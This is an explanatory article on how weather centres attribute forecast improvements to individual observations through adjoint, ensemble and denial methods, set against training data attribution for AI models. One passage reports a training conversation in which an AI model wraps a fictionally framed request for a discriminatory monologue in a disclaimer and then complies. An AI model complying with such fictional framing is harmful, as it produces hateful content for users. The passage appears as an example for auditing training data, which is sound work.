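# What weather forecasting's observation-impact methods teach about tracing AI behavior to training data

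## How do weather forecasts and AI models depend on their data?

Weather centers use observation-impact methods to estimate how much each measurement helped or harmed a forecast. Artificial intelligence has a similar but younger set of methods, called training data attribution, which estimate how a model's behavior depends on particular training examples or sources. The two use closely related mathematics, but forecasters have more experience applying it. They run their calculation daily and have spent about two decades checking it against the results of actually withholding data.

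Forecasters measure the impact of observations partly because new satellites cost billions of pounds (Dance, 2025), and the people who pay for them want evidence that they improve forecasts. AI researchers want to trace outputs to training data to answer questions of accountability and provenance, but their methods are less settled. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) still describes finding the training data that most influenced an output as "a fundamental open problem".

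### One cycle of a weather forecast

A weather model is a program that takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment and computes the state a few minutes later, repeating this step until it has a forecast for next week. To begin, it needs the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at every point of a global grid. No network of instruments supplies all of this. Observations are dense in some regions and nearly absent in others, and all contain errors. Forecasters fill the gaps with their own most recent short forecast, which they combine with new observations to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. This procedure is called data assimilation.

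Much of the published experience comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which produces global forecasts for its member states. ECMWF assimilates observations in 12-hour windows. Each cycle starts from the background, a short forecast that doesn't yet use the new observations. For each observation, the software subtracts the value the background predicted from the value the instrument reported, and the difference is called the innovation. If the background puts the temperature at an airport at 10.0 degrees and the thermometer there reads 12.2, the innovation is 2.2 degrees. Satellites measure radiation, not temperature, so the software first computes the radiation the instrument would have recorded if the background were right.

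The center combines the background with the reading, weighting each according to how large it expects its errors to be. It then spreads each correction to neighboring places and related quantities in a physically consistent way. For instance, the movement of a patch of moist air during the window implies a wind, so humidity data can correct the winds. ECMWF has done this since 1997 with a method called four-dimensional variational assimilation (4D-Var). As ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on the subject explains, 4D-Var repeatedly adjusts the starting point of the short forecast until the forecast agrees better with observations spread over space and time. The corrected estimate, called the analysis, is the starting point for the next forecast.

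That forecast also supplies the next background, so an observation continues to influence later cycles, though less each time. According to *From space to forecast*, by Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, forecasts without these regular corrections would quickly decline until they were little better than the local climate average.

A day or more later, the center can check the forecast. Nobody ever learns the true state of the atmosphere, so the center compares the forecast with a later analysis or later observations, both of which are imperfect. To explain the result, forecasters also have to reduce it to one number, the error measure. For observation impact, ECMWF usually squares the errors of a 24-hour forecast in wind, temperature and surface pressure, and adds them up over the globe in units of energy.

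ECMWF receives around 800 million observations a day, Modigliani and colleagues report. About 60 million of them, most from around 90 satellite instruments, pass quality control and become available for use. Fewer still are assimilated. Ingleby (2024), in the ECMWF training lecture *Data assimilation diagnostics*, gives the order of magnitude as ten million per 12-hour window, and a chart in the same lecture shows some 33 million in 24 hours. The main kinds of observation have quite different strengths, which Ingleby sets out roughly as follows.

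| Kind of observation | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weather balloons (radiosondes) | Wind, temperature and humidity in fine vertical detail | Few launch sites, large gaps |
| Aircraft | Wind, temperature, some humidity | Very uneven coverage; temperatures need correction for bias |
| Surface stations, ships and buoys | Pressure, temperature, humidity, wind | Sparse over oceans and deserts |
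| Microwave satellite sounders | Temperature and humidity over nearly the whole globe, even through ice cloud | Coarse vertical detail; bias; difficult over snow and ice |
| Infrared satellite sounders | Temperature and humidity over nearly the whole globe | Cloud blocks the signal; coarse vertical detail; bias |
| Radio occultation (delays in navigation-satellite signals that pass through the atmosphere) | Fine vertical detail, with no need for bias correction | Temperature only at upper levels, humidity only lower down |

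The number of observations of a given type is a poor guide to how much they affect a forecast. Measurements taken on the spot, such as those from balloons, aircraft and weather stations, are a small minority of the total, but Dahoui, McNally and Kuscu attribute around 30% of the estimated impact to them in *Evolution of observations usage in the ECMWF Operational atmospheric NWP system*. Some observations are also wrong. Ingleby describes a fault, discovered in December 2023, in which some Boeing 787s reported their latitude with the wrong sign, which put their measurements in the wrong hemisphere.

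### How training data shape an AI model

A large AI model is also a program full of numbers, but the numbers that matter here are its weights, the strengths of the connections between its simple processing units. Before training, the weights are useless. Developers show the model examples, typically passages of text from which it must predict the next word, and a formula called the loss scores how wrong its predictions were. For every weight, the training software calculates how a slight increase would change the loss. This list of slopes is called the gradient. The software then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with the next batch of examples. After this broad first stage, called pre-training, developers continue with smaller and more selective data, such as exemplary answers to users' questions or rewards for good responses.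 The final weights determine how the model behaves, including whether it answers correctly, refuses a dangerous request or repeats a falsehood.

*Data assimilation and machine learning*, another ECMWF lecture (Geer, 2025), shows how closely training an AI model resembles data assimilation. Both fit something to data by reducing a measure of misfit, and both use a gradient carried backward through the computation to find the direction of each adjustment. But data assimilation corrects the estimated state of the atmosphere and normally leaves the weather model alone, while training changes the model itself. Training also takes many more steps. In Geer's examples, one analysis needs about 160 runs of the model and its gradient code, while training even a small neural network needs 1.5 million. A training example's effect on an AI model therefore passes through many later updates before anyone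 sees a result.

Forecasters can regularly measure a forecast's error by comparing it with the weather that follows. Language models have no equivalent routine check, so an auditor has to choose which behavior to examine and how to score it.

### Three meanings of one question

Researchers in both fields ask which data made a result better or worse. That question has at least three meanings, and the answers can differ tenfold even in a toy case.

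In the airport example, the background temperature is 10.0 degrees. If ten thermometers there all read 12.2 and the center gives the background and each thermometer equal weight, the analysis is the average of the eleven numbers, 12.0 degrees.

One way to measure a thermometer's contribution is to share the credit among all ten. Together they raised the estimate by 2.0 degrees, and since they are identical, each gets credit for 0.2 degrees.

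If one thermometer is removed, the average of the remaining ten numbers is 11.98. Removing it therefore changes the average by only 0.02 degrees, a tenth of its credit, because the other nine readings then count for more.

One can also ask what would happen if an observation's weight changed slightly. Counting one thermometer at 99% of its normal weight lowers the estimate by about 0.00018 degrees. Multiplying that by a hundred gives 0.018 degrees, a decent approximation of the effect of removing the thermometer. The same method is far less accurate for all ten thermometers together. Scaling up the effect of a 1% cut to all their weights predicts a fall of 0.18 degrees, but removing them all returns the estimate to the background value, a fall of 2.0 degrees.

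The same distinction applies in real forecasting systems. In *Evaluating forecast impact of current and future observations*, Bormann, Burrows and colleagues (2021) distinguish what a sample of observations contributed in a given system from what would happen if the center did not have them. Healy, Bormann and colleagues (2024), in *Methods for assessing the impact of current and future components*, warn that removing a type of data that gets 20% of the credit will not make forecast errors 20% larger, because the assimilation gives more weight to the remaining data. Redundancy can also hide how much a forecast depends on its data. Bormann and colleagues show a Canadian experiment for the polar regions in which withholding several types of observation together harmed forecasts more than the sum of the losses from withholding each separately.

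Methods for AI models seem to divide along similar lines, judging by the survey in *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library for training data attribution. Some methods divide credit among examples within the training run that actually took place. Others fit a statistical model to many runs on different subsets of the data to predict the effect of leaving examples out. Influence functions, which a later section explains, use the effect of slightly changing an example's weight to approximate the effect of removing it. Web text is full of near-copies, which behave like the ten thermometers. Deleting one copy of a story may change almost nothing in a model that has learned the story from all of them.

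### Rerunning and tracing backward

The direct way to learn what data do is to remove them and rerun the system. In forecasting, this is called a denial experiment. The forecasting center reruns assimilation and forecasts without a chosen set of observations and compares the results with those of the full system. Denial experiments are the main kind of observing system experiment, a category that also includes trials of added data. Healy and colleagues call such experiments the "gold standard", provided that the rest of the system is complete and up to date. The AI counterpart is a retraining test, in which researchers retrain a model without chosen data and compare the real change in behavior with the predicted one.

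Reruns show the effect of removing data for any forecast range and any quantity of interest, but in forecasting they are slow, as much because of chaos as computing. The smallest change to a forecast can grow into different weather a week later, so a small real effect is hard to distinguish from noise. Adding one microwave sounder of a common type to the full system cuts the error of a five-day forecast by around 0.5%, and Healy and colleagues say that detecting this takes at least 500 forecasts, which is more than eight months of weather at two forecasts a day. The denial experiments that Bormann and colleagues present covered six months and tested five broad groups of data. Reruns are too slow for testing single satellite channels, let alone single observations. New data go through similar trials before a center adopts them. ECMWF began using cloud radar data from the EarthCARE satellite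 in its operational system on June 10, 2026 (ECMWF, 2026), and Meteorological Technology International wrote that nine months of testing had shown a modest benefit.

Retraining a leading AI model even once is usually impractical, so an auditor cannot check a thousand sources by retraining the model once for each. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and developing such a system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

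A forecast is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps, and for each step one can work out how a slight change in the input would alter the output. A single calculation can trace the gradient backward by starting from the error measure and working through these relations in reverse order. It gives, for every starting number, the amount by which the error would change if that number changed slightly. The code that does this is called the adjoint. Mathematically, it is the transpose of a linearized model, a version of the model in which every response is proportional to the change that caused it. AI developers call the same procedure backpropagation and use it at every step of training.

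Errico explains in *Adjoint Models as Analytical Tools*, a NASA lecture, that rerunning a forecast with one change gives the exact effect of that change on every aspect of the forecast, while one adjoint run gives the approximate effect of every possible change on one chosen measure. With three inputs, the choice between them hardly matters. Fukumori (2021) describes an ocean model with millions of inputs, for which a single run takes several days on a supercomputer. For that model, the adjoint is the only practical way to estimate the effect of every input on the chosen measure.

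However, the answer holds only for small enough changes. Errico (1997) notes in *What Is an Adjoint Model?* that meteorologists usually care about changes as large as the real uncertainty in the starting state, and that how well the approximation works for them depends on the weather, the length of the forecast and the quantity in question. ECMWF relies on the approximation only for forecasts of up to 48 hours. In the later lecture, Errico says that adjoint code "can be formally correct but useless" and tells users always to check it against the full model.

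The backward pass is practical to compute for AI models, but the gradient it produces for a single training example can contain billions of numbers. Liu and colleagues compress or factor these gradients, and they ran attribution on models of up to 110 billion parameters (another word for weights) with four high-end chips. Their speed tests scored 512 short training sequences at a time. Pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples, so the tests show that the hardware can handle the computation, but not how much computation a complete training set would require.

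### What a routine audit would be

A routine audit of training data would check and document which sources drive chosen behaviors of a model. The developer would decide in advance which behaviors to check and how to score them, for example by measuring how often the model complies with requests for hateful text. Results would mostly be grouped by source, such as one web crawl, one licensed archive or one batch of synthetic conversations, much as forecasters add up results by instrument. The developer would repeat the check for each new version of the model and keep the results to make changes easy to spot. ECMWF already does routine checks of this kind in weather forecasting, running its observation-impact calculation twice a day and publishing the statistics on its monitoring website.

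One-off exercises in AI hint at what an audit might find. *LoRIF* (2026), which introduces a gradient-based attribution method, includes a search through training data of OLMo-3-7B, an openly documented language model, for examples that two gradient methods both ranked as the most influential for many queries but that a text-similarity search missed. One was a fine-tuning conversation in which the user wraps a request for a discriminatory monologue in a fictional setting, and the model answer raises safety concerns, adds a disclaimer and then complies. A reviewer would want to see that conversation. But *LoRIF*'s ranking is still an estimate, and *DataDignity* (2026), which describes a tool for tracing answers to source documents, presents its scores as evidence for human review, not as proof of cause. Someone would have to remove the conversation and retrain the model to find out whether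 OLMo would then refuse more such requests.

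## How does the adjoint method divide a forecast's improvement among observations?

The calculation that ECMWF runs twice a day grew out of preparations for FASTEX, a field campaign on Atlantic storms in early 1997. Meteorologists used adjoint weather models to find places where a small error in the starting state was likely to grow into a large forecast error, so that they could take extra measurements there. When they assimilated the extra data, some forecasts improved and others got worse. *Diagnostics for Evaluating the Impact of Satellite Observations* (Baker and Langland, 2007) attributes this partly to targeting methods that ignored how the assimilation system would use the new measurements and which other observations it already had nearby.

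An adjoint weather model carries the gradient back only as far as the forecast's starting state. In 1996, Roger Daley, a visiting scientist at the US Naval Research Laboratory, derived equations that carry it back to the observations by applying the transpose of the assimilation system. Nancy Baker and Daley published the theory in 2000 with idealized examples. The seminar abstract *Observation adjoint sensitivity and the adaptive observation-targeting problem* describes Baker's test of the theory on a real forecast failure. The forecast started on February 7, 1999 and missed a strong trough along the US West Coast. Baker and Langland write in *Observation Sensitivity and the Mix of Observing Systems* that it was the Navy's worst three-day forecast for western North America in three years.

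These studies calculated sensitivity, which is how much the forecast error would change per unit change in an observation. Sensitivity alone isn't enough to determine whether an observation helped. A thermometer reading that agrees exactly with the background has an innovation of zero and barely alters the forecast, however sensitive the forecast is to that spot. Estimating an observation's impact therefore requires multiplying the sensitivity by the innovation. Rolf Langland's *Estimation of Observation Value Using the NAVDAS Adjoint System* described an early procedure of this kind that traced the error of a single forecast back to the observations. In 2004 Langland and Baker published a better version that compares two forecasts, one 24 hours long and the other 30.

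### Two forecasts for the same moment

The method is easiest to follow in an imaginary atmosphere that consists of one number. Its true value is 0, the background is 2, and two instruments report 0.5 and −1. The forecasting center assumes an error variance of 1 for the background and for each instrument. The weather model leaves the number unchanged.

The center first needs an error measure, e:

e = (xf − xt)ᵀ C (xf − xt)

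Here xf is the forecast, a column containing every predicted quantity at every grid point. The column xt holds the values that the center treats as the truth, normally a later analysis. C is the matrix of weights that puts all the errors into units of energy, joules per kilogram of air. The raised T marks a transpose, which turns a column into a row so that the product is a single number. In the toy atmosphere, C is 1 and e is the square of the forecast's distance from 0. Choosing a different e can change which observations look valuable.

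The analysis is the background plus a correction:

xa = xb + K δy

The column δy holds the innovations, and K is the gain. In a standard linear system,

K = B Hᵀ (H B Hᵀ + R)⁻¹

B describes the errors the center expects in the background, including how errors in different places are correlated, and R does the same for the observations. H converts the model's numbers into the values the instruments would report. An isolated observation gets more weight than one with close neighbors, because nearby observations partly repeat the same information. In the toy atmosphere, the two instruments measure the same thing equally well, so they have the same gain, 1/3. Their innovations are 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 and −1 − 2 = −3. The first lowers the estimate by 0.5 and the second by 1, so the analysis is 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5.

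The center now runs one forecast from the analysis and another from the background. In the Navy system, the background was already a six-hour forecast from the previous analysis, so running it for another 24 hours made it a 30-hour forecast. The forecast from the new analysis was 24 hours long and ended at the same moment. The two differ only because one of them used the latest observations, so the difference between their errors is the combined effect of those observations:

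δe = e(xfa) − e(xfb)

where xfa is the forecast from the analysis and xfb the forecast from the background. In the toy atmosphere, the squared error falls from 4 to 0.25, so δe is −3.75. What remains is to divide the −3.75 between the two instruments.

### From the total to the shares

The simplest route to the answer uses a piece of school algebra, a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b). Kalnay, Ota and colleagues (2012), in *A simpler formulation of forecast sensitivity to observations*, apply it to the two squared errors:

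δe = (xfa − xfb)ᵀ C [(xfb − xt) + (xfa − xt)]

The calculation so far is exact. In the toy atmosphere, the forecasts differ by −1.5 and their errors sum to 2.5, so the product is −3.75.

The difference between the forecasts comes entirely from the observations. They changed the starting state by K δy, and a linearized weather model, M, estimates what this change becomes a day later: xfa − xfb ≈ M K δy. Putting this into the equation and transposing gives a sum with one term for each observation. Langland and Baker's version runs the adjoint twice, once along each forecast. Gelaro and Zhu (2009), in *Examination of observation impacts derived from observing system experiments*, use the same formula for NASA's system. For a global error measure, it is

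δe ≈ δyᵀKᵀ[MbᵀC(xfb − xt) + MaᵀC(xfa − xt)]

| Symbol | Meaning | Toy atmosphere |
|---|---|---|
| δe | Change in the error measure due to the latest observations | −3.75 |
| δy | Innovations, one per observation | −1.5 and −3 |
| K | Gain, the weights that turn innovations into corrections | 1/3 and 1/3 |
| xfb | Forecast from the background | 2 |
| xfa | Forecast from the analysis | 0.5 |
| xt | Later analysis, used as the truth | 0 |
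| C | Weights that combine different kinds of error | 1 |
| Mb | Weather model linearized along the forecast from the background | 1 |
| Ma | Weather model linearized along the forecast from the analysis | 1 |
| ᵀ | Transpose; Mbᵀ and Maᵀ are adjoint models, and Kᵀ is the adjoint of the assimilation | Turns the column of two innovations into a row |

The center evaluates the formula from right to left. It weights the errors of each forecast by C and runs the adjoint model backward along that forecast to the starting time. It then adds the two results and applies the transposed gain, which gives one number for each observation. Multiplying that number by the observation's innovation gives the observation's impact.

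In the toy atmosphere, the two forecast errors add up to 2.5. Multiplying by the gain of 1/3 gives about 0.83 for each instrument, and multiplying that by the instrument's innovation gives its impact. The instrument that reported 0.5 has an innovation of −1.5 and an impact of −1.25. The one that reported −1 has an innovation of −3 and an impact of −2.5. Together they account for exactly −3.75.

The less accurate instrument got twice the credit. Its reading of −1 was off by 1, while the other instrument's reading was off by only 0.5. But the background was much too high, and the reading of −1 lowered it twice as far as the other reading did. The method scores how far an observation moved the forecast in a helpful direction, given the effect of the other observations, so an inaccurate reading can score well. As with the ten thermometers, the shares don't predict what would happen if one instrument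 were removed.

The center can add up the impacts by instrument, satellite channel or region without rerunning anything. Calculating the impacts takes about as much computing as rerunning the analysis and forecast once, according to Gelaro, Langland and Todling in *Recent developments in the use and understanding of adjoint-derived estimates*.

### Running the assimilation backward

Many centers already had an adjoint weather model, but applying Kᵀ required new work. The matrices in an operational system are too large to store, so programmers need a procedure that gives the same result as multiplying by Kᵀ, the transpose of K.

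This was fairly easy for the Navy, whose assimilation system solved the equation for K directly, so programmers could reuse its routines in a different order. NASA's system worked differently, and its programmers first wrote an adjoint of the assimilation code line by line. A new four-dimensional version of the system then made that adjoint obsolete. *Computation of observation sensitivity and observation impact in incremental variational data assimilation* (Trémolet, 2008) describes a way to avoid writing another one.

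Trémolet's solution relies on the fact that the analysis minimizes a cost, which adds up its misfit to the background and its misfit to the observations. The second derivatives of this cost form the curvature matrix, or Hessian:

A = B⁻¹ + HᵀR⁻¹H

The gain can be written as K = A⁻¹HᵀR⁻¹, and its transpose as Kᵀ = R⁻¹HA⁻¹. The assimilation software already solves a system of equations involving A to produce the analysis. Trémolet has the software solve it again with the gradient of the forecast error as the input, then apply H and R⁻¹, which the software also has. One variant reuses information that the solver saved while producing the analysis, so it needs very little extra computation.

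The curvature also explains the gains in the example. The background and the two instruments each contribute 1, so the curvature is 3 and each instrument's gain is 1/3. Adding data raises the curvature, so each reading moves the analysis less. A third instrument of the same quality would raise the curvature to 4 and reduce every gain to 1/4.

This calculation assumes that the analysis depends linearly on the innovations, which is only approximately true because H is often nonlinear, especially for satellite data. Forecasting centers therefore linearize H, solve, and repeat the process around the improved estimate. Because the observations have already changed that estimate, they influence the gain as well as the correction. Accounting for this fully would require derivatives of the gain, which Trémolet considers impractical in an operational system. Gelaro and Zhu, whose system repeated the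 process twice, only partly accounted for this effect.

### Why a single gradient gives too much credit

A simpler method, the first-order approximation, multiplies the gradient of the error at the background by the correction. It needs only one forecast and one adjoint run, but it overestimates the improvement in the toy atmosphere. The error there is x², which has a slope of 4 at the background value of 2. The correction is −1.5, so the estimated fall in error is 6, while the actual fall is 3.75.

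The prediction is too large because the slope gets gentler as the estimate approaches the truth, falling to only 1 at 0.5. If the analysis had landed exactly on 0, the gradient would have predicted a fall of 8, twice the real fall of 4. Trémolet explained this factor of two in *First-order and higher-order approximations of observation impact* (2007). It arises whenever the error measure is quadratic and the analysis is near the measure's minimum. Real systems come close to this. Gelaro, Langland and Todling report that in NASA's forecasts for July 2005, the first-order approximation overestimated the benefit of the observations by roughly a factor of two.

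Averaging the slopes at the two ends fixes this. In the example, the slopes are 4 and 1, so their average is 2.5, and 2.5 times −1.5 is −3.75. This is the trapezoidal rule from calculus, which is exact here because the slope of a quadratic changes at a constant rate. The two terms in Langland and Baker's formula average the gradients in the same way. The gradient of a squared error contains a factor of 2, which cancels the ½ from averaging, so neither appears in the formula. Because each adjoint run follows its own forecast, the formula also allows for some of the weather model's nonlinearity.

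One could instead halve the first-order result. Gelaro (2009), in slides also titled *Recent developments in the use and understanding of adjoint-derived estimates*, calls this tempting but dangerous when the forecast is poor. Suppose bad readings had moved the toy analysis from 2 to −3. The squared error would have risen from 4 to 9, an increase of 5. Halving the first-order result gives a decrease of 10, so observations that made the forecast worse would be counted as helpful. Multiplying the average of the two slopes, 4 and −6, by the change of −5 gives the correct increase of 5.

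The choice mattered much less for ranking the main observing systems, because Gelaro found that the approximations gave different totals but hardly changed each system's share. The same is true in the example, where the first-order impacts are −2 and −4 and the second instrument still gets two-thirds of the credit.

A drawback of the better formula is that an observation's score can change when a different instrument's reading changes. The first-order weights depend only on the background, but the two-forecast weights also depend on the analysis, and therefore on every observation.

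In the example, with both gains fixed at 1/3, the first reading alone would move the estimate from 2 to 1.5 and cut the squared error by 1.75. The second alone would move it to 1 and cut the error by 3. These cuts add up to 4.75, but the two readings together cut the error by only 3.75, because both push the estimate in the same direction and so remove some of the same error. The formula subtracts half of the surplus from each cut, which gives the scores of 1.25 and 2.5. An equal split is reasonable, but the data don't show that it is the correct one.

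According to Trémolet, such interactions can distort the results when a lightly weighted observation moves the analysis in the same direction as a heavily weighted one, or when two observations of similar weight largely cancel each other. The effect appeared small in NASA's tests of large groups of observations. But Gelaro, Langland and Todling write that nobody had shown it to be negligible in general, and Baker and Langland caution that the conclusion may not hold for small groups. Totals for an instrument type are therefore more reliable than the score of a single balloon.

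### Checking the total

The estimated impacts should add up to the real change in forecast error, so centers can check the calculation with little extra computation. In this closure check, they run both forecasts with the full weather model, measure how much the error changed, and compare that change with the sum of the estimated impacts. The two match exactly in the toy atmosphere because its model is linear.

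In NASA's system, the impacts added up to about 85% of the true change. Baker and Langland found about the same for the Navy between November 2006 and early January 2007, and the estimates closely followed the day-to-day rises and falls. They attribute the shortfall mainly to omissions in the adjoint model. The full weather model simulated convection and other moist processes, but the Navy's adjoint didn't, and neither did NASA's.

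The Met Office, the UK's national weather service, tested that explanation. In *Forecast-error-sensitivity to observations in the UM*, Marriott and Lorenc (2011) recovered about 80% of the true change without moist processes and about 95% with them. They also simplified the procedure by combining the errors of the two forecasts first and then running a single adjoint, linearized around the average of the two forecasts. Both forecast errors are still essential, but a second adjoint run brought no benefit. The Met Office's linear model probably helped make the second run unnecessary, since its designers built it to imitate the growth of changes of realistic size instead of infinitesimal ones.

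A closure check is good evidence that the linear model works for the forecasts in question, but it tests only the total. Scores of −3 and −0.75 would also add up to −3.75. If the scores account for 85% of the improvement, the check doesn't show which observations should get credit for the other 15%. If the adjoint leaves out moist processes, a disproportionate share of the missing credit may well belong to instruments that measure humidity.

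Even a perfect total would have a narrow meaning. Groff's doctoral dissertation, *A New Quantitative Framework for Application of Ensemble Forecast Sensitivity to Observations* (2021), points out that impacts are always relative to the other observations in the same analysis and to a background that already contains information from all earlier observations. If a satellite has kept the background accurate for months, its score for today includes only what it added today.

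### Replacing the adjoint with an ensemble

Some weather models have no adjoint. For these models, *Estimating observation impact without adjoint model in an ensemble Kalman filter* (Liu and Kalnay, 2008) presents a method that uses an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states, instead of tracing the physics backward. Suppose the forecasts that start with a warmer temperature at one weather station also tend to have stronger winds over Ireland the next day. That correlation gives an estimate of how correcting the temperature at the station would change the wind forecast.

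Kalnay and colleagues later found a simpler and more efficient formula:

δe ≈ [1/(N − 1)] δyᵀ R⁻¹ Ya Xfᵀ C [(xfb − xt) + (xfa − xt)]

N is the number of forecasts in the ensemble, and xfb and xfa are now ensemble averages. Ya contains each member's difference from the average at the starting time, expressed as the values the instruments would report. Xf contains the same members' differences from the average at the forecast time. Their product, divided by N − 1, gives the covariance between what an instrument measures and what the model later predicts. This covariance, with R⁻¹, replaces both the transposed gain and the adjoint model. Ensemble assimilation systems already produce nearly all of these quantities.

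In the toy atmosphere, a perfect ensemble would give the same answer as the adjoint. The error variance of the analysis is the inverse of the curvature, 1/3. The model changes nothing, so the covariance between start and forecast is also 1/3. Dividing by the instruments' error variance of 1 gives a weight of 1/3, and the impacts are again −1.25 and −2.5.

Real ensembles are far from perfect because they are small. *Forecast Sensitivity*, by Mahajan, Groff and colleagues, compares several centers' systems. The two ensemble versions had 50 and 80 members, while a global weather model has many millions of variables. With 80 members, two unrelated quantities will typically show a chance correlation of about 0.11, positive or negative. With 10 members the figure is 0.33. Each false correlation gives an observation some credit or blame for weather it had nothing to do with, and this can happen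 in millions of places.

Forecasters assume that correlations between distant places are mostly noise, so they use localization, which reduces the correlations as distance from the observation grows and ignores them far away. This works well for the analysis, where everything happens at about the same time. But over a longer forecast, the effect of an observation travels with the weather. A correction over the Atlantic may matter most over Europe two days later, outside the area that a fixed localization covers.

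Kalnay and colleagues measured the problem in a small model with 40 variables arranged in a ring, which the meteorologists Lorenz and Emanuel had designed for such experiments. They simulated an observation at every point every six hours and deliberately made the forecast model slightly wrong. With 40 ensemble members, localization was unnecessary, and the adjoint and ensemble methods performed almost identically for the first two days. With 10 members, the results were quite different. The table, calculated from their results, shows the average estimated error reduction as a percentage of the true reduction.

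| Method | 1-day forecast | 3-day forecast | 5-day forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjoint | 70% | 62% | 59% |
| Ensemble, no localization in the impact estimate | 111% | 107% | 99% |
| Ensemble, fixed localization | 89% | 50% | 21% |
| Ensemble, localization moved by extra model runs | 84% | 84% | 73% |
| Ensemble, localization moved at a constant speed | 96% | 71% | 49% |

A center that compared the methods only by average closure would have wrongly chosen the version without localization. Its average was nearly right because chance errors cancel over thousands of forecasts, but it was much less accurate than the adjoint for individual forecasts. Adding a fixed localization made the individual estimates more accurate, but the average for long forecasts then fell far too low.

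Moving the localized area along with the weather recovered much of the loss. The more accurate way to move it requires an extra forecast for each observation, which is impractical for an operational system. Moving the area at a constant speed takes almost no extra computation and still worked clearly better than leaving it in place. In the real atmosphere, however, the right speed and direction vary with place, height and weather.

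Kalnay and colleagues also gave one of the 40 simulated instruments errors four times as large as the assimilation system assumed. Averaged over 1,000 assimilation cycles, the adjoint and ensemble methods both identified it clearly. With only 100 cycles, it was still identifiable, but the other instruments' scores were much noisier, especially with the adjoint method.

It is less clear how well the two approaches agree on real weather. Mahajan and colleagues present a comparison covering the winter of 2014–15, in which the Japan Meteorological Agency ran both approaches and the US National Weather Service contributed a second ensemble version. Although the localization followed the flow of the weather, the adjoint and ensemble values still differed, and the researchers could not yet explain why.

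## What do forecasting centers do with the results?

Ingleby lists seven organizations that were using the adjoint method for routine monitoring or experiments by 2024: ECMWF, the Met Office, Météo-France, the Japan Meteorological Agency, NASA, the US Naval Research Laboratory and Australia's Bureau of Meteorology. The US National Weather Service uses the ensemble method, the Japanese agency has both, and Canada's weather service runs a hybrid.

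Healy and colleagues report that ECMWF keeps a database with an impact score for every assimilated observation, so its staff can look up the scores later, even for a single weather station. The scores occasionally jump to implausible sizes, which Ingleby tentatively links to gravity waves, and ECMWF leaves those dates out of its statistics. According to Mahajan and colleagues, one center in a later comparison discarded about 30% of its cycles because of spurious impacts.

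### Totals and averages

Centers usually publish both the total impact and the average impact per observation for each type of data. The two can look very different. *Assessing the Impact of (Wind) Observations in the NASA GEOS-5 Forecast System* (Gelaro, 2011) gives these shares for NASA's system from September to December 2010. Radiances are satellite measurements of radiation.

| Region | Radiances, share of observations | Radiances, share of impact | Winds, share of observations | Winds, share of impact |
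|---|---|---|---|---|
| Globe | 80% | 46% | 12% | 33% |
| Northern Hemisphere | 67% | 31% | 19% | 41% |
| Southern Hemisphere | 89% | 59% | 6% | 20% |
| Tropics | 89% | 42% | 7% | 42% |

On average, a wind observation therefore had several times the impact of a radiance, but the radiances had more impact in total. A space agency choosing its next instrument and a weather service deciding whether to close a balloon station would need different columns of this table.

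Ranking data by average impact per observation can also put unusual data at the top. In the Navy's system in September 2007, weather balloons had the largest total impact, followed by satellite winds and a microwave sounder. Per observation, two kinds of pseudo-observation ranked highest: surface pressures from Australia and artificial reports that the system generated from tropical cyclone warnings. Baker and Langland caution that both groups were small enough for interactions between observations to affect the result, though the ranking had held for several years.

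Sorting the results by observation time is also useful. In one of Ingleby's examples from ECMWF, observations from the last quarter of the 12-hour assimilation window accounted for 52% of the impact, and those from the first quarter for 8%. Ingleby explains that the model can adjust many variables over the window to fit data at its end, and adds that denial experiments show the same pattern. The latest data are so the most valuable, and since June 2019 ECMWF has used a configuration that lets it include more observations that arrive late.

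### Following the observing network over time

Centers can also use stored scores to see how their own systems have changed. At ECMWF, microwave measurements of humidity provided 6.2% of the total impact in summer 2006 and 17.6% in April 2023. ECMWF had added several instruments and learned to use their readings in cloudy and rainy areas, where it had previously discarded many of them. Over the same period, the share of microwave temperature measurements fell from 35.5% to 14.7%, and that of infrared sounders from 28.0% to 18.8%. These shares could fall without the instruments getting worse, because all the shares add up to 100% and a gain for one type lowers the others even if their contribution in joules per kilogram stays the same.

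Changes can also show up within weeks. When airlines grounded their fleets in March 2020, the number of aircraft reports and their share of the impact both dropped, then slowly recovered. Radio occultation's share rose that spring as ECMWF began using data from two more groups of satellites. One group belonged to the company Spire, which supplied data temporarily because of the pandemic. ECMWF stopped using Spire's data at the end of September.

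Aeolus, a European satellite that measured winds with a laser, provided about 4% of the total impact when ECMWF began using its data in January 2020. Healy and colleagues consider that very large for a single prototype and attribute it to the scarcity of wind data, especially in the tropics. The share was still about 3% in April 2023, the month before the data ended.

Forecasting centers have used some of these figures to argue for funding. In 2020, a report from a surface station in the Pacific islands had more than four times the impact of one from the United States or Europe. ECMWF published the comparison in support of the Systematic Observations Financing Facility, a World Meteorological Organization initiative to pay for such stations. The Navy likewise used its scores to justify keeping certain military balloon stations open. However, the Pacific figure depends on measuring error over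 the whole globe. Healy and colleagues acknowledge that a European weather service concerned mostly with tomorrow's weather at home would value its own dense network more highly.

Ingleby points to an opportunity to put barometers on more drifting buoys. Pressure readings from these buoys have a large impact on forecasts, particularly in the Southern Ocean, but only 60% of the buoys carry a barometer.

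### From a bad score to its cause

A persistently harmful score is a reason to investigate. Baker and Langland describe one such investigation. In January and February 2006, Navy staff noticed that winds from MTSAT, a Japanese geostationary satellite, were consistently making forecasts worse. A group at the University of Wisconsin had derived these winds by tracking features across successive satellite images.

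A map of the impacts showed that the harm was in the Southern Hemisphere, and a map of the innovations showed that the satellite winds there were also much slower than the background winds. The staff decided to drop all MTSAT winds more than 39 degrees from the point directly beneath the satellite, and checked the decision with a denial experiment covering February 16 to March 27. Without those winds, five-day forecasts in both hemispheres stayed as accurate as before for about three hours longer.

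Meanwhile, the staff had contacted Wisconsin, where the producers quickly found the fault. Their software didn't give each line of the satellite image its own time stamp. Calculating a speed requires the time between two positions, so the missing time stamps biased the winds, and the bias grew toward the south. After the producers fixed the software, the impacts and innovations returned to normal. The staff had used the scores to locate the problem, but it took people who knew how the winds were made to find the cause.

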